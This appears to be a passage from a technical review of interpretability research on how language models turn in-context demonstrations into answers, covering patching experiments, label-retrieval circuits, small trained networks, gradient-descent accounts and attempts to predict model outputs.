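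Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found a clearer boundary in Olmo 7B Instruct, an open-weight model. They patched the final token's state between two versions of a question with the correct option in different positions, and patching layer 24 changed the answer. When the position stayed the same but the symbols changed from letters to numbers, the important layer was 29. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the option's position and layer 29 its symbol.

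Results with unusual option letters support this. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's intermediate states at first favoured A, B, C or D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right letters only at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B did the same at layer 23. There would be no switch if late layers only increased confidence in a letter the model had already chosen.

However, some of the late computation in Olmo only raises the model's confidence. The late MLPs raised the scores of all four letters about equally. Giving three demonstrations instead of none hardly changed overall accuracy, but it raised the letters' scores in the last three layers, so the chosen letter received almost all of the probability.

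The option and its letter can also appear at different tokens. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to identify the winning option, then shuffled the letters without retraining the probes. At the line break after the last option, the probes still identified the right option's place from the middle layers, but not its new letter. Just before the answer, in late layers, they identified the letter but not the place. Wong and colleagues report that patching along the probes' directions also supports two steps, in which the model first selects an option and then finds its letter.

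*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a similar order in a task that pairs names with attributes and then asks about one name. Swapping the two pairs keeps the final name the same but changes its place in the list. The outputs of an earlier group of heads were similar when the place matched, regardless of the name. The outputs of a later group also reflected the specific token. This is a correlation across 40 prompts, so it is weaker evidence than the patches in Olmo.

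In these studies, the model probably does convert an option into a symbol, but it seems to work from the option's place in a list, such as "first option". In the cake prompt, several demonstrations share the class "pleasant", so no single place corresponds to the answer.

### From a country to its capital or calling code

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes an intermediate state closer to "pleasant". In the paper's main task, each demonstration pairs a city with its country's capital, as in "Nantes, Paris", or with its country's calling code, as in "Nantes, 33". The prompt never names the country, but the model needs it for both versions.

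Suppose one prompt uses calling codes and ends with Oshawa, in Canada, while another uses capitals and ends with Florence. The study patched the outputs of two neighbouring heads in layer 24 of Gemma 2 27B from prompts like the first into prompts like the second. The model then tended to favour "Ottawa". Ottawa is the answer to neither prompt, so the model must have combined the country from the first with the type of answer the second calls for.

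With 20 demonstrations and universities in the source prompts, one set of such patches moved the expected capital into the model's top ten words at least 73% of the time and made it the top word over 40% of the time. Without the patch, the capital usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. With two demonstrations, the patch had little effect, although the heads' outputs already differed noticeably between countries. A 2-billion-parameter version of the model had a weaker and noisier form of the same mechanism.

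This is good evidence for a conversion, and the demonstrations determine what the model converts the country into. The second step also requires the model to recall that Ottawa is Canada's capital, so it involves more than choosing words. The evidence that particular heads set the type of answer is less direct. Their outputs were similar whenever the type matched, even with the demonstrations' answers shuffled so that only the type remained.

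### From a rule to a word

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied a task that needs no stored knowledge. Each demonstration is a sequence of three unrelated words, in which the third repeats either the first (the rule ABA) or the second (ABB):

```
lamp^river^lamp
chair^cloud^chair
stone^button^
```

Earlier work divided the task into three stages. First, abstraction heads at the third word of each demonstration encode which earlier word that word repeats. Then, at the final token, induction heads predict which word of the query should come next (here, the first), and retrieval heads fetch that word, "stone".

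Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 17% with one demonstration to 99% with ten. The model used mostly the same heads throughout, but their effects grew. The leading induction head's effect on the answer grew about eightfold, and the leading retrieval head's grew almost sixfold. So the extra demonstrations strengthened both the choice of rule and the final retrieval.

Wessel then patched head outputs from prompts with ten demonstrations into prompts with none. Patching seven induction heads and nine retrieval heads raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 56%, while patching only the retrieval heads raised it to 18%. If the retrieval heads' outputs simply contained the answer word, patching them alone should have raised accuracy more. This argument is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where patching only the retrieval heads raised accuracy to 48%, compared with 36% for only the induction heads.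 Both prompts had the same query words, so some of these patches may have contained the answer.

This objection applies less to the induction heads' outputs. In Llama, patching in outputs from prompts with entirely different words worked as well as using outputs from prompts with the same query, so the outputs seem to encode the rule rather than a word. In Gemma, the patches from prompts with different words were about 70% as effective.

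The most direct evidence for a conversion comes from experiments with function vectors. Wessel made a vector for each rule from prompts with ten demonstrations, added it to prompts with no demonstrations, and then set the outputs of the induction or retrieval heads to zero.

| Gemma 2 2B, no demonstrations | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Vector added | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Vector added, induction heads removed | 65.0% | 89.0% |
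| Vector added, retrieval heads removed | 13.0% | 28.5% |

The vector can't contain the answer to a new query, so the model still needs its retrieval heads to turn the rule into a word. It mostly doesn't need the induction heads, because the vector supplies what they would have computed.

The main weakness is that Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it. At its original strength, it raised accuracy on ABA to only 2%. A random vector of the same length as the amplified one left accuracy at or near zero, so the vector's direction matters as well as its size. But a vector this large could push the model into states that real demonstrations never produce.

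## Networks built or trained to perform the task

The models described so far learned from huge amounts of ordinary text, so it is hard to find out why Qwen3-4B has a gate, or whether a model could work without one. With a small network, the experimenter can choose what every training prompt contains, change one thing and retrain, and check each weight against a prediction. But a network trained on only one task differs from a large model because it has no knowledge of English and no tendencies learned from ordinary text to override.

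### A label circuit with hand-set weights

Gao and Gao hand-wrote the weights of a small transformer, with three attention layers and no MLPs, to perform the lookup they describe in Qwen3-4B. In the first layer, writer heads copy each sentence's class to its label token and the query's class to the final token, while another head marks any label that has appeared before. In the second layer, one head averages these marks at the final token to produce the gate signal. In the third layer, reader heads match the query's class to the stored classes and copy the labels directly to the output layer.

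| Prompt and intervention | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|
| No label repeats | +0.24 |
| No label repeats, gate signal added | +0.73 |
| Labels repeat | +0.83 |
| Labels repeat, repeat detector removed | +0.39 |
| Repeat detector removed, gate signal added | +0.84 |
| The same, with the signal deleted from the readers' queries | +0.39 |

Removing the writers reduced the margin to zero. The network's parts are therefore sufficient to retrieve labels and gate the retrieval. The network has no copiers or suppressors, so the basic behaviour doesn't need them.

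Building the network by hand doesn't show that training would produce the same parts, and the interventions mostly confirm that the wiring works as designed. The network also skips the difficult step of determining a sentence's class from its words. Its input already contains the class, so the first layer can copy it, whereas Qwen3-4B has to infer that warm bread is pleasant.

When Gao and Gao capped the output of each reader, the margin rose from 0.16 nats with one reader to 0.49 with three, 1.25 with eight and 2.53 with twenty. Weak heads can therefore produce a confident answer together. But these readers are interchangeable, unlike those in Qwen3-4B.

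### Training a network on labels alone

Gao and Gao also trained four-layer networks with 3.4 million parameters from scratch. The vocabulary had 48 words, each belonging to two of eight hidden classes, and a "sentence" was three words with exactly one class in common. They drew new labels from a set of 32 tokens for every prompt, so a network couldn't memorise which label went with which class.

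In all six initial runs, the network learned the task abruptly, between 8,000 and 30,000 training steps. Swapping the state at a label token moved the margin by 7 to 11 nats, and one or two heads in the last layer read that state. Training alone therefore produced both the storage at label tokens and the lookup. It did not produce a gate, since the margin was about the same whether or not labels repeated, and the direction that should have separated the two kinds of prompt did so little better than chance.

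The likely reason is that copying a label from a matching demonstration always gave the right answer in the training data, so training never rewarded a network for not copying. Gao and Gao then changed half of the prompts so that no label repeated and the right answer was a random label absent from the demonstrations, which made copying always wrong on those prompts. In four of five runs, the network learned this version of the task, and in all four it had much smaller margins when no label repeated.

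To test whether a gate caused the difference, they steered the final token along the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. The table gives margins in nats and, in brackets, the effect of a random direction of the same length.

| Run | Labels repeat | Steered towards "no repeats" | No label repeats | Steered towards "repeats" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 0.7 (7.0) | 1.8 | 1.8 (1.5) |
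| 2 | 9.0 | 1.1 (5.8) | 2.3 | 8.0 (1.8) |
| 3 | 8.7 | 8.1 (7.1) | 2.0 | 4.0 (0.9) |
| 4 | 8.7 | 7.3 (8.2) | 2.0 | 2.9 (1.9) |

Steering along this direction worked clearly better than steering along a random one in three of the four runs, but it worked both ways in only one. So the direction is part of the gate, but probably not all of it.

The margins alone would be weak evidence, because the new training data require different answers on the two kinds of prompt, so any network that learned the task had to tell them apart. Gao and Gao suggest that pretrained models have a gate for a similar reason, since a few words that never repeat are poor evidence that a text contains a consistent mapping. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that such a penalty can produce a gate, not whether ordinary text imposes that penalty.

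### The order in which the parts appear

OLMo-2 is a family of language models whose developers released copies of the weights, called checkpoints, from different points in training. Gao and Gao tested six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model and five of the 7-billion-parameter model, with 30 prompts of each kind per checkpoint. They report that copying a repeated label appears first, then withholding a label when none repeats, and finally retrieval by class.

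Neither model shows the whole sequence. Both models could copy repeated labels at their first checkpoint. The smaller model gave a label on 60 to 73% of prompts without repeats at its first three checkpoints, and on 3 to 17% at its last three. The drop came between 315 billion and 839 billion training tokens. The larger model was already down to 17% at its first checkpoint, after 42 billion tokens, so the order of its first two steps is unknown. Only the larger model retrieved by class at any checkpoint, with a positive margin by 630 billion tokens. Its accuracy at that point was 67% (20 of 30 prompts). Random guessing between two labels would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

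The order makes sense, since a model must be able to copy before it has anything to withhold or select. But the parts changed roles during training. Removing the repeat detectors from the fully trained small model made it give a label on 73% of prompts without repeats, up from 17%. The account of Qwen3-4B predicts the opposite. The larger model responded the same way as the small one early in training, but like Qwen3-4B by the end.

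Size alone can't explain why the small model never learned the task, because Gao and Gao found readers and a working gate in Qwen3-0.6B.

### Recognising a task or copying from the context

Whether a network learns to look things up depends partly on how varied its training data are. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own probabilities of moving from one state to another. The network received a sequence from one of *K* chains, with no indication of which, and had to predict the next state.

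A network can do the task well either by memorising all *K* tables and using the sequence only to recognise the chain, or by counting what has followed the current state so far. To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues ablated one connection at a time and measured how much the predictions changed.

The networks that counted used a version of an induction head that averages over what followed each earlier occurrence of the current state. If 7 followed 3 in six of eight cases, the network would assign 7 a probability of about three quarters after another 3. Nothing in this mechanism represents the answer separately from the symbol 7.

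The networks that memorised worked differently. They encoded each pair of neighbouring states, averaged the results, and combined the average with the current state:

$$\varphi_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

Here $\hat\pi_n$ gives the predicted probabilities for the next state. The encoder $\lambda$ has to be non-linear, so the circuit needs an MLP before the averaging. If $\lambda$ were $A s_{i-1} + B s_i$, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs and would lose the information about which state follows which.

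Gibson and colleagues patched $\varphi$ from a sequence of chain B into a run on chain A, and the network then predicted from B's table. For instance, if 3 usually leads to 7 in chain A and to 2 in chain B, a patched run on chain A that has reached 3 should predict 2. The network must have combined the identity of chain B with the current state from chain A. So $\varphi$ is an intermediate variable with a causal role, but it identifies the task, like the vectors that Hendel and colleagues moved between prompts. The answer first appears when the second MLP produces the prediction. The task couldn't reveal a separate verbalization stage, because the states are also the output symbols.

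The networks memorised when there were fewer than about 94 chains. Above that number they learned to count first, but with up to an estimated 7,000 chains they would switch to memorising if training continued. The lower threshold seems to depend on which circuit forms first. Slowing the learning of the counting circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the second MLP the identity of the chain raised it tenfold. A large language model could therefore have both mechanisms, one for tasks that were common in its training data and another for new mappings like "foo" and "bar".

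### Algebra with letters that have no fixed meaning

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removed the fixed meaning of the inputs as well as the labels. It used groups, sets with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, such as the hours on a clock under addition. Each training sequence assigned random letters to the elements and listed 200 facts. On a three-hour clock, *r* might stand for 0, *p* for 1 and *q* for 2, which gives facts like *pp* = *q*. In the next sequence, *p* would mean something else.

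A four-layer transformer became almost perfect at this, even when neither the fact in question nor its reversed form appeared in the sequence. It also solved groups of eight elements that were absent from its training. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues traced three mechanisms:

- **Copying.** One head in the last layer finds an earlier statement of the same fact and copies its answer. Patching this head raised the probability of the right letter by 0.91 on average, while no other head exceeded 0.08. It also copies from reversed facts, so it may answer *qp* from *pq*, even in groups where the order matters and the answer is wrong.
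- **Recognising the identity.** Combining any element with the identity (0 on the clock) leaves it unchanged. If *rp* = *p* appears earlier, *r* must be the identity and *rq* must be *q*. One head raises the scores of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowers the score of the identity.
- **Cancellation.** Suppose the question is *pq* and the sequence contains *pp* = *q* and *pr* = *p*. Two different elements can't give the same result when combined with *p*, which rules out *q* and *p* and leaves *r*. The model promotes every letter in the group and demotes the ones that other facts exclude.

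The last attention layer's output separates questions that contain the identity from those that don't, regardless of the letters or group used. Steering other questions along the direction that separates the two kinds made the model give both letters in the question nearly equal scores. When Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues also inserted a false fact that made one of the two letters look like the identity, that letter's score fell and the model answered with the other one.

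For cancellation, they trained a 16-dimensional subspace of the same layer's output to carry the set of candidates. Transferring the subspace's values between sequences produced the expected letter 99.8% of the time. However, they chose the subspace because it produced those letters, and only one MLP separates it from the output, so it could consist mostly of letter scores rather than the set of candidates. Consistent with this, probes for the candidates partly aligned with the output layer's vectors.

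The model therefore has an intermediate variable that describes the question ("one of these is the identity"), but it seems to compute the answer directly as scores for letters. None of the three mechanisms requires a state for "the element 0" that a later stage converts to *r*. An earlier layer might still contain such a state, since these interventions were all in the last layer. Either way, a model can solve an abstract problem in context without first forming an answer independent of the output symbol.

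This model also learned to copy facts early, before it improved on the identity and on cancellation, which both involve lowering the scores of wrong letters. It learned problems that require chaining several facts last, and its accuracy on them remained around 60%.

#### Keeping the context and the query apart

*Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares learning from context with recalling labels stored in the weights. The researchers trained transformers on images of handwritten characters and examined the state at the query image. Few networks were good at both recall and using the context. The states clustered by character in networks that were good at recall, but in those that were good at using the context, they shifted according to the label that the demonstrations gave that character.

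The main comparison is weak evidence about whether the network forms an answer before it produces the output symbol. A network that first recognised the character and then looked up its label should represent both at some point, but the comparison used the last layer, where only the label still matters. It also involved no interventions.

Chen and colleagues propose a more relevant alternative architecture, which computes one vector from the demonstrations and another from the query, then outputs their inner product. It works without any intermediate answer. They also show that a simplified attention layer already has this form, where the demonstration vector is a sum of the demonstration inputs weighted by their labels. The same sum is central to the theory that in-context learning is a kind of regression.

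### In-context learning as gradient descent

In the standard set-up, from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each demonstration is a vector $x_i$ paired with a number $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. Every prompt has a new random $w$, and the network must predict the number for a new vector $x_q$. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a transformer solves such problems by training a small linear model inside its activations, while its own weights stay fixed.

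Let the small model predict $Wx$, and let its loss be the average squared error on the demonstrations. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

If $W$ starts at zero, the prediction for the query after one step is

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

An attention head without the softmax computes exactly this if its keys are the $x_i$, its values are the $y_i$ and its query vector is $x_q$. For example, if two demonstrations pair (1, 0) with 2 and (0, 1) with -1, then for the query (3, 1) and $\eta = 2$ the sum is 2·3 - 1·1 = 5, which is correct because $w$ is (2, -1).

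There is unusually strong evidence that training finds this solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on regression problems, and its predictions matched those of one step of gradient descent, including on inputs outside the training range. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the ones they had derived by hand, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that the best possible single layer for such data implements one step of gradient descent.

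#### What the theory implies about intermediate states

With several layers, each layer can perform another step. The final token would then hold a rough prediction that improves from layer to layer, and the position of each demonstration would hold the part of its label that the fit doesn't yet explain. No state in this construction holds $W$ itself, only its effect on the predictions. If language models worked like this, researchers would see the answer improve gradually, with no boundary between an inference stage and a verbalization stage.

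Von Oswald and colleagues extend the idea towards real transformers in two ways. An MLP can first turn the inputs into features, so that the regression applies to something like pleasantness instead of raw words. When inputs and labels are separate tokens, the first attention layer can merge each pair. A two-layer network trained in this format became sensitive to neighbouring tokens just before its performance jumped to that of one gradient step. This merging resembles how writers in Qwen3-4B add a sentence's class to its label token.

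Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, instead matching a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was worse with softmax attention and the usual rescaling. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares, the exact solution, and much less with a single gradient step. Many procedures end at the least-squares solution, so matching predictions can't show which steps the network takes. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that late layers encode the vector $w$ in a non-linear form. Like a function vector, this encoding would describe the task rather than the answer.

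#### Why label retrieval doesn't settle the question

Gao and Gao found no step in their circuit that resembles a gradient update, and they describe in-context learning in their setting as retrieval. But on their task, the two accounts are hard to tell apart. Write the class of each sentence as $x_i = 1$ for pleasant and $-1$ for unpleasant, and the label as $y_i = 1$ for "foo" and $-1$ for "bar". Every product $y_i x_i$ is then 1, and with $\eta = 1$ a single step gives

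$$\hat y = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i x_q = x_q$$

The answer is already right, so a second step would have no error to correct. The sum is also a lookup, because it weights each label by how well its sentence matches the query. The circuit in Qwen3-4B uses a softmax, which changes the weights but still bases them on that match. Finding no repeated updates on this task therefore doesn't refute the regression account. Finding a lookup doesn't confirm it either, because nearest-neighbour methods also weight labels by similarity. Results from networks trained only on regression can't establish that a language model uses the same method on text.

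Problems with numerical labels and overlapping inputs would distinguish the accounts. Suppose the input (1, 0) has label 2 and (1, 1) has label 3, so $w$ is (2, 1). A single similarity-weighted sum gives $2.5\eta$ for the query (1, 0) and $1.5\eta$ for (0, 1), and no value of $\eta$ produces both correct answers, 2 and 1. A model that gets such problems right needs further steps or another method. If it uses gradient descent, the states at its label tokens should come to encode the remaining error in later layers, whereas in a simple lookup they would keep encoding the label.

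## Predicting the answer a model will give

A good account of how demonstrations lead to an answer should help researchers predict what a model will do. They could use it to predict the effect of an intervention, such as a patch meant to change the answer from "bar" to "foo". They could also use it to predict the model's answer to a new prompt without intervening, or its accuracy, meaning how often it will be right across many prompts or which ones it will get right.

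Most of the evidence for a causal pathway concerns interventions. Tao and colleagues, for instance, used their hypotheses to predict that a swap in the right layers would produce "cat". That prediction doesn't show how Gemma-7B will judge a new pair of sentences without an intervention. Anyone who can patch a model can also run it to get its answer to an ordinary prompt. Knowledge of the pathway is most useful where running the model isn't enough, such as for predicting how behaviour will change with longer prompts or larger models, or for judging whether an answer is right.

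### How much attention the matching labels get

In Gao and Gao's lookup, reader heads compare the query's class with the classes stored at the label tokens, then copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao tried to predict one step of this lookup on new kinds of prompt, using a formula for the share of a reader head's attention that goes to the matching labels.

The formula follows from the softmax, which exponentiates the score of each position and divides by the total. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so one can set the score of a non-matching label to zero. Each non-matching label then adds $e^0 = 1$ to the total. Each matching label adds $e^L$, where *L* is its score. Let *C* stand for everything else, which includes the first token, where readers put the attention they don't use, and the words and arrows of the prompt. If *n* of the *N* labels match the query, then

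$$\text{share} = \frac{n e^L}{n e^L + (N-n) + C}$$

Each head has its own *L* and *C*, and the empirical claim is that both stay the same when the prompt changes. (Gao and Gao split *C* into two constants, but only their sum affects the result.)

Take a made-up head with *L* = 2 and *C* = 20, so that each matching label adds about 7.4. With twelve demonstrations in two equal classes, six labels match, and the share is 44.3 / (44.3 + 6 + 20), or 0.63. The same two constants give these predictions for other prompts:

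| Prompt (illustrative head) | Matching labels | All labels | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve demonstrations, two classes | 6 | 12 | 0.63 |
| Twelve demonstrations, six classes | 2 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Four demonstrations, four classes | 1 | 4 | 0.24 |
| Eighteen demonstrations, two classes | 9 | 18 | 0.70 |

Gao and Gao fitted the constants for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations and two to six classes. The fitted formula was within 0.1 of the measured share of attention on the matching labels for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. That margin is easy to meet for many of these heads, because they give the matching labels only a few hundredths of their attention and almost any small prediction would be within 0.1.

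A better test keeps the constants and changes the prompt. On prompts with only one label per class, the median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. Errors this small are surprising, because no label repeats in these prompts, so the gate should be closed, which raises the first token's score and therefore *C*. If *C* in the made-up head came entirely from the first token, raising that token's score by 2 nats would cut the share from 0.24 to 0.05. Perhaps most of the tested heads respond only weakly to the gate.

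The formula failed on longer prompts. Before measuring attention with eighteen demonstrations, Gao and Gao set a target of a median error below 0.07. The median errors were 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and the formula overestimated attention for more than 90% of heads.

The reason is that a head's attention to matching labels hardly grows when the prompt contains more of them. One Qwen reader gave them 0.18 of its attention when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine, so each label got less. The strongest Qwen readers also kept 0.34 to 0.36 of their attention on the first token at both prompt lengths. According to the formula, this share should have fallen as labels were added. Gao and Gao can't explain why the shares stay so constant. Part of the error may have a simpler cause, since *C* includes the words of the demonstrations, and a prompt with eighteen demonstrations has about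 50% more of these words than the shorter prompt.

Even where the formula works, it describes only the model's attention, and it takes as given which labels match the query. Predicting an answer such as "foo" would also require knowing the strength of each head's output and the effect of the suppressor heads, among other things.

### Demonstrations against word meaning

Labels like "foo" and "bar" have no meaning that could compete with the demonstrations. To study labels with such a meaning, Gao and Gao wrote prompts with twelve demonstrations about four distinctions, such as animals against food or English against Spanish. They used each prompt with natural labels ("animal" for animals) and with flipped ones ("food" for animals). They scored both versions by the margin by which the model favoured the label that the demonstrations called for.

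Suppose the margin has a part *R* that follows the demonstrations and a part *P* that follows the meaning of the words. With natural labels the two parts favour the same word, and with flipped labels they favour different ones:

$$\text{natural} = R + P, \qquad \text{flipped} = R - P$$

*R* is half the sum of the natural and flipped margins, and *P* is half their difference. In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, the natural margin was 2.18 nats and the flipped one was -0.03, so *R* is about 1.07 and *P* about 1.10. With flipped labels, the effects of the demonstrations and the word meanings nearly cancel. At 8 billion parameters, *R* is 3.90 and *P* is 2.85, which leaves 1.05 nats in favour of the demonstrated label. The table gives the values in nats for all model sizes. The last two margins for the instruction-tuned model are calculated from its *R* and *P*.

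| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 4B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* (demonstrations) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 | 7.30 |
| *P* (word meaning) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 | 6.75 |
| Natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 | 14.05 |
| Flipped labels | -0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 | +0.55 |

Both parts grow with model size, but *R* grows faster. This is a simple way to describe Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models follow flipped labels better. A gradual change in the balance between *R* and *P* is enough to change the answer, so a model doesn't need to acquire a new ability at some size.

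Instruction tuning multiplied both parts by about 2.5. The margin with natural labels rose to about 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one, while the margin with flipped labels stayed close to zero. Multiplying every output score by 2.5 would have much the same effect, making the model more confident without changing which of two labels it chooses.

Any two margins can be split this way, because they always have a half-sum and a half-difference. The split would become a prediction if another way of measuring *R* gave the same value. With labels like "foo" and "bar", *P* should be about zero, so the margin should be close to *R*. It was 0.32, 0.87, 1.62 and 2.43 nats at the four sizes, much smaller than *R* each time. So demonstrations have more influence when the labels are real words, and one can't predict the margins in the table from results with "foo" and "bar" alone. This fits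 with Gao and Gao's finding that many more heads help to copy a word like "animal" than an arbitrary token.

Some evidence suggests that *R* and *P* depend on different parts of the model. Removing the MLPs outside the late layers lowered the margin in Qwen3-4B by 3.8 nats with natural labels but by only 1.1 with arbitrary ones, so these MLPs probably carry much of the word meaning. Gao and Gao also removed heads one at a time to find those that lower *P*. From the smallest model to the largest, the effects of these heads added up to 1.7, 2.1, 3.6 and 4.0 nats, increasing with the flipped-label margin.

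They suggest that this suppression of word meaning helps larger models follow flipped labels. That is plausible, but four rising numbers are weak evidence, because the summed effect of the readers also rose at every size. Part of the increase could also come from testing more heads, since they tested 288 in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the two larger ones.

*R* and *P* are averages over 96 pairs of prompts. They can suggest whether a model will usually follow flipped labels, and so roughly predict its accuracy, but they don't predict its answer to a particular prompt. An average margin near zero could come from a model whose margin is near zero on every prompt, or from one with large margins that favor the demonstrations on half the prompts and the word meanings on the other half.

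### Predictions made in advance

Gao and Gao wrote down their predictions before running the experiments on word labels, model size and instruction tuning. This is unusual in the field, and it makes the failed predictions informative.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The 1.7B model has a negative margin with flipped labels | +0.14 nats, with an interval that includes zero |
| The 0.6B model has a margin below 0.3 nats with rare made-up labels | 0.62 nats |
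| The suppressors' summed effect grows at every step in size | It rose to 3.8 nats at 4B, then fell to 3.3 at 8B |
| Adding the gate signal once clearly raises the margin at every size | The effect at 4B was not clearly above zero |
| Adding twice as much of the gate signal always works better | No difference at 8B |
| Instruction tuning raises *P* but not *R* | Both rose |
| At most ten more heads in layers 28 to 35 of Qwen3-4B matter for word labels | 37 did |

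The first two rows cover average margins on unaltered prompts, the instruction-tuning prediction compares such margins in two models, and the other predictions cover interventions. Several predictions about the direction of a change were correct. *R*, *P* and the flipped-label margin all rose with size, and removing unnamed late heads helped SmolLM3 and Llama with flipped labels by about 0.4 nats.

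Knowing the circuit therefore seems to help more with predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Some of the directions could have been predicted correctly without it. For example, anyone who had read Wei and colleagues would have expected larger models to do better with flipped labels.

### One wrong demonstration

Flipped labels set every demonstration against the meaning of the words. Jiao and colleagues set one demonstration against the others. In their main task, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times, and the model has to work out which:

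```
4 ? 5 = 9
6 ? 2 = 4
7 ? 3 = 10
2 ? 6 = 8
5 ? 3 =
```

Three of these demonstrations use addition and one uses subtraction, so the majority answer is 8. In a second task, demonstrations give the meanings of invented words, and one gives a wrong colour. The four models, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, did badly on both tasks without demonstrations, so they had to rely on the prompt.

A single wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. Accuracy fell even when the prompt also contained seven correct demonstrations. The same error did more harm at some positions in the prompt than at others.

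The errors are fairly predictable. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one in the operator task, the new answer followed the wrong demonstration's operator 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time in Llama-3.2-3B. Choosing at random between the two wrong operators would produce this result about half the time. This pattern helps predict answers to new prompts without access to the model's internal states, but it applies only once the model has made an error and doesn't identify which prompts will cause one.

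The internal measurements help to explain why a model can follow the wrong rule. With three demonstrations of the right rule and one of the wrong rule, the logit lens gave the right rule a probability of 0.39 in a late layer and the wrong rule 0.22, so the right rule was less than twice as probable despite having three times as many demonstrations.

Jiao and colleagues then looked for two groups of heads. The first, which they call vulnerability heads, attend strongly to one position in the prompt, and their output changes a lot when the demonstration there is wrong. The second, susceptible heads, are mostly in late layers and favour the right rule much less after the corruption. Removing either group should reduce the errors if these heads cause them.

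Removing these heads did help, but usually not by much. Across four models, two kinds of head, and the removal of five, eight or ten heads, two of the 24 results were improvements of more than 10%, and about half were below 2%. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing five vulnerability heads had no effect, removing eight improved accuracy by 11%, and removing ten improved it by 8%. Removing random heads always lowered accuracy, so the chosen heads do seem to play a part. Jiao and colleagues also successfully predicted the effect of an intervention on a different task: removing the susceptible heads they had found with the invented words improved performance on the corrupted operator task by 3.8% on average.

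Jiao and colleagues told the models to think step by step in the accuracy tests, but asked directly for the name of the operator when they used the probes and the logit lens. The two sets of results may therefore not describe the same process. In the accuracy tests, the wrong rule could have prevailed during the written reasoning rather than inside a single pass through the network.

### Predicting answers from the outside

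A different approach is to treat the model as a black box and work out what an ideal reasoner would answer. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, did this with small transformers trained on a fixed number of tasks. In one setting, each task was an urn with its own mix of coloured balls. The network saw a series of draws from one urn and had to predict the next ball.

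Two ideal strategies are possible. The memorizing strategy assumes that the urn is one from the training data and weights each training urn by how well it explains the draws. The generalizing strategy allows for any mix of colours. Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%, and three of the first four draws are red. The memorizing strategy then gives the first urn a probability of 94%, and red a probability of 0.76 on the next draw. The generalizing strategy, if it treats all proportions as equally likely at the start, gives red a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67.

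Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the network's output will be a weighted average of the two:

$$p = w\,p_M + (1-w)\,p_G, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})$$

$p_M$ and $p_G$ are the memorizing and generalizing predictions, and *t* is the number of training steps. $\Delta L$ is how much lower the average loss on the training data is for memorizing than for generalizing. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the two strategies, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data each needs. When $\eta$ is zero, the weight is one half, and the predicted probability of red is about 0.72.

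Memorizing more urns takes more data, so the second term favours generalizing at first. The first term grows with training and can eventually exceed the second. This would explain why networks sometimes learn a general method and later switch to memorizing, as Gibson and colleagues also observed.

Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have to be fitted to the network's behaviour in each setting. With these fitted, the formula predicted outputs throughout training, including at combinations of training length and number of tasks not used for fitting. On average, R² was 0.97 for a regression task, rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and agreement with the network was 0.92 for a classification task.

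This formula predicts answers to unaltered inputs very accurately without using the network's weights. But it requires knowing every training task and the distribution the tasks came from, which nobody knows for a language model trained on web text. The tests also used sequences from tasks in the training data. Even accurate predictions don't show how the network computes its answers.

#### Adding up evidence in a language model

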